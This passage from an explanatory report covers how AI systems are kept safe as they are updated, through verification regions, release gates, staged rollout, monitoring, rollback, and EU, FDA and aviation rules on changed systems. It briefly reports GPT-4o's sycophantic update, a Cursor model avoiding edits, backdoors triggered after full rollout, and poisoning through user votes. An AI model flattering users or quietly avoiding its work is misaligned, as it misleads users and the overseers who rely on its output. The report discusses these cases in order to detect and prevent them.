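A small loss of safety can matter a great deal if it affects a position on the agent's usual route. With ordinary training, the agent's behavior became unsafe in only 12% of the dangerous positions, but nine in ten journeys ended in a hole.

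The lake in this test had only 16 squares. On larger lakes of up to 64 squares, SafeAdapt remained perfectly safe but did slightly worse on the new task. The method also assumes that the agent always takes its preferred move and that someone can list every dangerous situation, which nobody could do for an agent that reads email and browses the web.

### Regions for very large models

*Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026) tests a related method on models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. The method verifies a ball around the current parameters, then verifies another when training reaches the edge. The permitted step shrinks as models grow, and is about 12 times smaller for a model with 100 times as many parameters. A chain of balls recovers much of the lost movement, but it amounts to verifying the model again at intervals, and the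 safety margin can shrink from one ball to the next. The safety check for the language model used only ten prompts, which is enough to show that the mechanism runs but provides very little evidence about safety in use.

A companion paper, *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026), argues that developers should not rely on a classifier to decide which updates are safe. If safe and unsafe updates overlap in the features the classifier uses, it will sometimes approve an unsafe one. To keep the total risk low over an unlimited number of updates, the classifier must reject more and more safe ones. A sound verifier avoids this problem because it never approves an update that breaks the stated requirement. The argument against classifiers is persuasive, but using a verifier moves the difficulty to the requirement, which someone still has to write down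 and check.

### Release gates and test sets

Most developers have no proof of this kind, so they rely on tests before release. A release gate automatically blocks any new version that fails them. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes a system in which developers can require, for example, that accuracy rise by at least two points or that no more than 10% of answers change.

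A limit on changed answers can catch harm that doesn't show up in average accuracy. The earlier update fixed 700 errors but made 500 new ones, so it changed at least 1,200 of 10,000 answers, or 12%, and the 10% limit would block it. An update that only fixed 200 errors would raise accuracy by the same amount and would pass.

The gate is only as reliable as its test set, which becomes less reliable with repeated use. Developers who learn whether each version passed can gradually fit later versions to the set's particular cases, even unintentionally. *A Data Quality-Driven View of MLOps* (2021) recommends using a final test set only once or hiding it from developers, but notes that both are often impractical. The table shows how many labelled cases Renggli and colleagues' basic method needs to measure accuracy to within one point with 99.99% reliability.

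| What the developer tests | Labelled cases needed |
|---|---|
| One model | 46,000 |
| 32 models, with the results hidden from developers | 63,000 |
| 32 models, with each pass or fail visible | 157,000 |
| 32 models, with a new test set for each | About 2 million |

The third figure is so much larger because a series of 32 pass-or-fail results can turn out in 2³² ways, each of which might lead developers to a different model, and the test set has to be large enough for all of those models. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) also warns that the simple correction for several models fails when later models depend on earlier results. By contrast, a developer with a certified region would need only the 46,000 cases in the first row for any number of updates, as long as they all stayed inside the region.

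For simple tasks, these numbers are more manageable than they look. Renggli and colleagues estimate that two to four engineers can label 30,000 to 60,000 cases in a day at two seconds each. Two seconds is not enough to judge a medical image or a long chatbot answer. Their improved methods need up to 100 times fewer labels for some common conditions, and accepting an error of five points instead of one reduces the third figure to 6,279.

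A regression suite, a stored collection of cases that every version must pass, is also limited to problems that someone has thought of. OpenAI's tests did not measure sycophancy, so the GPT-4o update passed them. Stored attacks go out of date when the parameters change, and an accuracy test would miss the linear update above, which cut the certified radius by two-thirds without changing the score. A useful suite therefore needs new attacks on each version. It also needs new ordinary cases because, as Renggli and colleagues acknowledge, a gate with a fixed test set cannot detect changes in the world.

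### Staged release, monitoring and rollback

Some problems appear only in use, so developers often give a new version to a small share of users first. This staged release works well for common failures but poorly for rare ones. If a fault affects one conversation in 100,000 and the first stage handles 10,000 conversations a day, the developer has about a 10% chance of seeing the fault on any given day. It would take 30 days to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Staged release is even less effective against a backdoor, because an attacker can wait until everyone has the new version before using the trigger.

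Monitoring has to continue after full release for the same reason, but it depends on a signal that reveals the harm. A sudden rise in crashes or complaints is easy to notice, but a change in which questions the system answers correctly may go unnoticed until someone checks the outcomes. Users may also reward a harmful change, as they did when GPT-4o flattered them. Cursor's engineers caught their model avoiding edits because they were tracking how often it made them.

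A developer who finds a problem can roll the system back to an earlier version. This requires a stored copy of everything that affects behaviour, including the parameters, prompts, software and settings. If an answer changed because of new notes in stored memory, restoring the parameters alone would not correct it, since the notes would still be there.

To roll back an update, the developer also needs to know which earlier version is safe, which is harder when updates are frequent. Rollback can reintroduce security flaws that attackers have since learned about. It also cannot recall an email that an agent has sent or restore a database that it has deleted, so such actions need a check before they happen.

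## What law and product certification require of systems that change

Developers have mostly been free to choose whether to use release gates, staged releases and rollback. The EU's AI Act will add legal duties for high-risk systems. A system is high-risk mainly because of its use, for example if it ranks job applicants or is a safety component of a product such as a medical device.

General chatbots are not high-risk in themselves, so these duties would probably not have covered the GPT-4o update. But a company that builds a chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). CERRE is a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft.

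### What Article 15 requires

Article 15, as published on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires a system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in all three throughout its lifecycle. It sets no numerical thresholds and requires the Commission only to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. They must also resist unauthorised third parties who try to change a system's behaviour by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Providers must take measures "where appropriate" against data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality, but they are not required to make a system immune to attack.

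For systems that continue to learn after release, a separate clause requires providers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. For example, a police tool might wrongly mark many reports from one district as false. Officers would then investigate fewer of them and confirm fewer crimes there, so the next round of training data would seem to show that the tool was right.

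The learning clause covers feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence its inputs, but it does not mention forgetting. Suppose engineers retrain a tool for judging burglary reports on reports of online fraud, and it gets worse at judging burglary reports. The clause does not cover this loss because no feedback loop caused it, though the general duty of consistent performance should. A provider who followed only the learning clause could check carefully for feedback loops and never retest the system's old abilities.

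### When an update creates a new system

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most of the listed uses, including employment and education, the provider does this itself, as the European Commission's *Article 43* page sets out. Biometric systems need an outside assessor, called a notified body, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications.

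A substantial modification requires a new assessment. As CERRE explains, this is a change made after release that was not foreseen or planned in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Anyone who makes such a change, including a customer, becomes the provider of the modified system.

The threshold is unclear for systems that learn. The definition covers a change that affects compliance, but the European Commission's *Recital 128* page refers to any change that "may affect" it. Since retraining alters parameters that serve many different inputs, almost any retraining may affect compliance. CERRE illustrates the difficulty with a recruiting tool assessed for entry-level shop jobs:

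| Change to the tool | Is it a substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| Also judge employees for promotion, using company records and video | Probably, if the first assessment did not anticipate it |
| Use it for every job the company advertises | Unclear, because it affects more people but works as before |
| Retrain it on the last twelve months of applications | Unclear, because results may shift between demographic groups |
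| Adjust the scoring weights and lower the cut-off | Unclear, because the risks may change although the code and training data do not |
| Replace the underlying general-purpose model | Depends on what the first assessment anticipated |

Under the EU's general guide to product rules, a provider that substantially modifies a product need not repeat tests of anything the change did not affect. This works well for a machine with a new motor and an old casing. It is harder to apply to a neural network, because training it on school mathematics can weaken its refusals of harmful requests. The provider may have to rerun the old tests to find out what the training affected.

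The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements, defines substantial modification in nearly the same way. Under draft Commission guidance on that law, the test is whether an update enables new attacks or changes the likelihood or impact of known ones. Unless the original risk assessment had anticipated it, giving an agent a lasting memory would probably count as a substantial modification, because a planted instruction could then survive into later sessions.

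Staged release also raises the legal question of which trials count as real-world testing. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. High-risk systems have a regulated route for such tests. CERRE warns that treating every trial with outside users as real-world testing could heavily burden providers, while a loose reading of the exemption could weaken the Act.

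### Changes fixed in advance

Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. A change to such a system is not a substantial modification if the provider had already determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Recital 128 adds that the assessment must have examined the change. Otherwise, a provider could list a wide range of future changes without showing that any of them was safe.

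The recital describes learning as automatic adaptation, which may not include retraining by engineers. Planned retraining could still avoid a new assessment, because the definition of substantial modification excludes changes foreseen in the first assessment.

The provider also has to decide which version to compare each update with. Suppose the provider of the linear classifier promises that no update will lower the score of an assessed case by more than 0.5. In the earlier example of forgetting, each training step lowered the input's score by exactly 0.5. If engineers compare each version only with the previous one, every step passes, and after four steps the score has fallen from 2 to zero. If they compare each version with the one originally assessed, the second step fails. CERRE says that changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment, which supports comparing with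 the version originally assessed.

A limit on scores would also allow some harmful updates. One earlier update left the example's score at 2 but cut its certified radius from 0.02 to about 0.007. The provider would have to promise a minimum radius as well to exclude such updates.

CERRE points out that providers can choose how broad to make the first assessment. A broad assessment leaves room for more changes later, but presumably requires more evidence at the start.

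### The amended dates

No provider has to comply with Article 15 yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most high-risk duties, which were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the Act, gives the amendment's date as 8 July 2026.

According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment, education and law enforcement, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The reasons given in the amendment for the delay are late standards and guidance, and slow progress in setting up national authorities. The Commission had proposed tying the start to the availability of standards, but the Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates.

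Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. If one unit was lawfully sold before then, later units of the same type and model are also exempt. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

This exemption could discourage useful updates. The recital explaining it does not specify whether retraining on new data changes a system's design, so a provider who feared losing the exemption might not retrain a model even if its accuracy was falling.

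The amendment also covers changes made by someone other than the original provider. The original provider must give the new provider adequate technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. These duties do not apply if the original provider clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

### Standards for robustness

A provider who follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the requirements that the standard covers. The Commission requested standards for high-risk AI in May 2023, and the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Only one harmonised standard had appeared by October 2026.

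That standard, EN 18286:2026, covers quality management (Ingenieros.es, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, 2026), meaning how a provider organises its work. A company could have excellent procedures for approving updates and still approve a fragile model if its tests did not include a strong attack.

The most relevant standard here is prEN 18229-2, a draft on accuracy and robustness. Its comment period in Serbia closed on 6 January 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute (ISS) entry for the draft, *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025* (2025). In November 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness in how these standards are developed.

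The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers mathematical proofs of robustness. It explains how to "select, apply and manage" formal methods for neural networks, according to *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2*, Genorma's catalogue entry for the proposed European version. A companion report, 24029-1, gives an overview of robustness assessment. The stated scope of 24029-2 includes a methodology but no minimum level of robustness, so two providers could both follow it and prove robustness to input changes of very different sizes.

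### The Spanish supervisor's guide

The non-binding robustness guide from AESIA, the Spanish supervisor, applies the measures for learning systems to any system that its provider retrains, even one that does not learn automatically. Under the guide, providers and deployers should ensure that repeated training does not reduce accuracy, robustness or performance. AESIA identifies catastrophic forgetting as a risk and suggests methods such as elastic weight consolidation and replay.

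It also recommends measuring backward transfer, which is the average change in performance on earlier tasks after the model has learned later ones. Suppose accuracy on one task falls from 90% to 80% while accuracy on another rises from 85% to 87%. Backward transfer is then

(−10 + 2) / 2 = −4 points

The average understates the loss on the first task, so a provider should also report results for each task. The earlier results for GEM showed that accuracy on clean inputs is not enough either.

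One of AESIA's examples has a similar weakness. To test a police tool that detects false reports, the provider randomly changes 5% of the words in each report and checks whether the answers stay stable. This is a reasonable test of accidental variation, but an attacker would choose the words that matter most. Random changes hardly affect even the fragile linear classifier.

AESIA's guide suggests the Hippocratic License, the RAIL licences and a seal from the Ethicas foundation as schemes for certifying robustness. The licences set ethical conditions on the use of software or models, which may discourage harmful uses but are not evidence of robustness. The same section mentions formal methods, which can provide such evidence.

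AESIA last revised the guide in December 2025, before the amendment, and plans to update it.

### Change plans for medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a medical device and a plan for changing it at the same time. Congress gave this arrangement a legal basis in 2022, and the FDA reissued its guidance for AI devices in August 2025. A predetermined change control plan has three parts:

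- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each change, with criteria it must meet
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together

The manufacturer can then release updates that follow the plan without filing a new application, whether people or software install them. The device must keep its intended use. A change outside the plan needs a new application if it is significant enough under the ordinary rules, and a change to the plan itself generally needs one too.

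For example, the maker of a classifier that detects fractures could plan to retrain it whenever hospitals adopt a new X-ray machine. The plan might require the retrained classifier to detect at least 90% of fractures in images from the new machine. To test for forgetting, it might also require that the detection rate on images from older machines fall by no more than one percentage point.

Such a condition is useful only if the test is large enough. If the classifier detects 94% of fractures and the test contains 500 of them, the standard error of the measured rate is

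√(0.94 × 0.06 / 500) ≈ 0.011

or about 1.1 points. A one-point loss could easily be chance. Reducing the standard error to a quarter of a point would take about 9,000 fractures, although testing the old and new versions on the same images would probably reduce the number needed.

The requirement to consider all the changes together addresses a problem OpenAI had with GPT-4o, where each change looked beneficial alone but the combination did harm. The manufacturer must look for such effects in a written assessment, although it may still fail to predict them.

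### Aircraft

Aviation authorities have been more cautious about systems that learn in operation. The EU Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models that are trained before approval and then frozen, and excludes learning in operation. In November 2025 the agency proposed more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap also distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays the same until someone installs a new version, from "learning" AI, which changes during use.

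An airline can still get an improved model, but the manufacturer has to treat it as a change to the approved design. Under EU rules, a change with no appreciable effect on airworthiness counts as minor, and an approved design organisation can often approve it itself. Major changes generally need approval from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency.

The AI Act mostly leaves aviation to its own laws. Under the amendment on EUR-Lex, the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it adopts aviation rules, without interfering with the sector's existing procedures for assessment and enforcement. Article 15 will therefore influence these rules but not directly replace them.

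The systems differ in what someone attests and how long the approval lasts:

| Rules | What someone attests | Version covered | What triggers a new assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system meets the Act's requirements | The assessed version and changes fixed in advance | A substantial modification |
| AESIA's guide | Nothing binding, but the provider documents test results | Each version tested | Retraining or another relevant change |
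| US medical devices with a change plan | The device meets the FDA's requirements for safety and effectiveness | The authorised version and later ones that follow the plan | A significant change outside the plan, or a change to the plan |
| EU aviation | The design meets airworthiness requirements | The approved design, with its model frozen | A design change, with review according to its importance |

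### Can anyone foresee the effects?

The main argument for approving changes in advance is speed. If researchers discover an attack on a medical classifier, a manufacturer whose approved plan covers the repair can retrain, test and release the model without waiting for a new approval. Without such a plan, patients may depend on a model with a known weakness until the new approval is granted. With a plan, the manufacturer also has to choose its tests and limits before it sees the results, so it can't easily relax them for a version it wants to release.

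The main objection is that a provider can foresee the change but not all its effects. CERRE gives the example of a hospital where one system estimates each patient's risk before surgery and another uses the estimate to set alarm thresholds on the ward. An update made under the first system's approved plan improves its accuracy for elderly patients. Suppose it correctly lowers one patient's estimated risk from 24% to 18%, and the ward system sets stricter alarms only above 20%. The patient no longer gets the stricter alarms. If the ward system's designers chose the 20% threshold to suit the old estimates, the alarm could come too late, even though nobody changed the ward system and neither product has had a substantial modification.

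Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues argue in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that the Act relies on procedures from other product laws, and that the resulting risk classification takes too little account of risks specific to AI. They also question whether several of these procedures are suitable for assessing AI systems.

Poisoning strengthens the objection, because a plan that lets a system learn from its users also gives attackers an approved way to change it. In the experiment where a single user's votes taught a model false financial news, general test scores barely moved. The poisoned version would have passed under a plan whose only criteria were such scores.

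These objections justify keeping plans narrow, but they do not show that advance approval is a mistake. A full assessment of every update would delay repairs and still not reveal effects it does not measure. Advance approval seems easiest to defend for a system with one well-defined task, such as finding fractures, where doctors can later check the answers and the manufacturer can test old and new cases separately.

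The AI Act's rules on substantial modification are much harder to apply to general-purpose agents. CERRE notes that these systems usually have no initial conformity assessment, so there is no approved version to compare an update with. An agent with access to a company's files might also begin to do high-risk work, such as comparing job candidates, without anyone having deployed it for that purpose. The Act's rule on changes of purpose assumes that a person or company decided to make the change, and CERRE considers it poorly suited to such cases.
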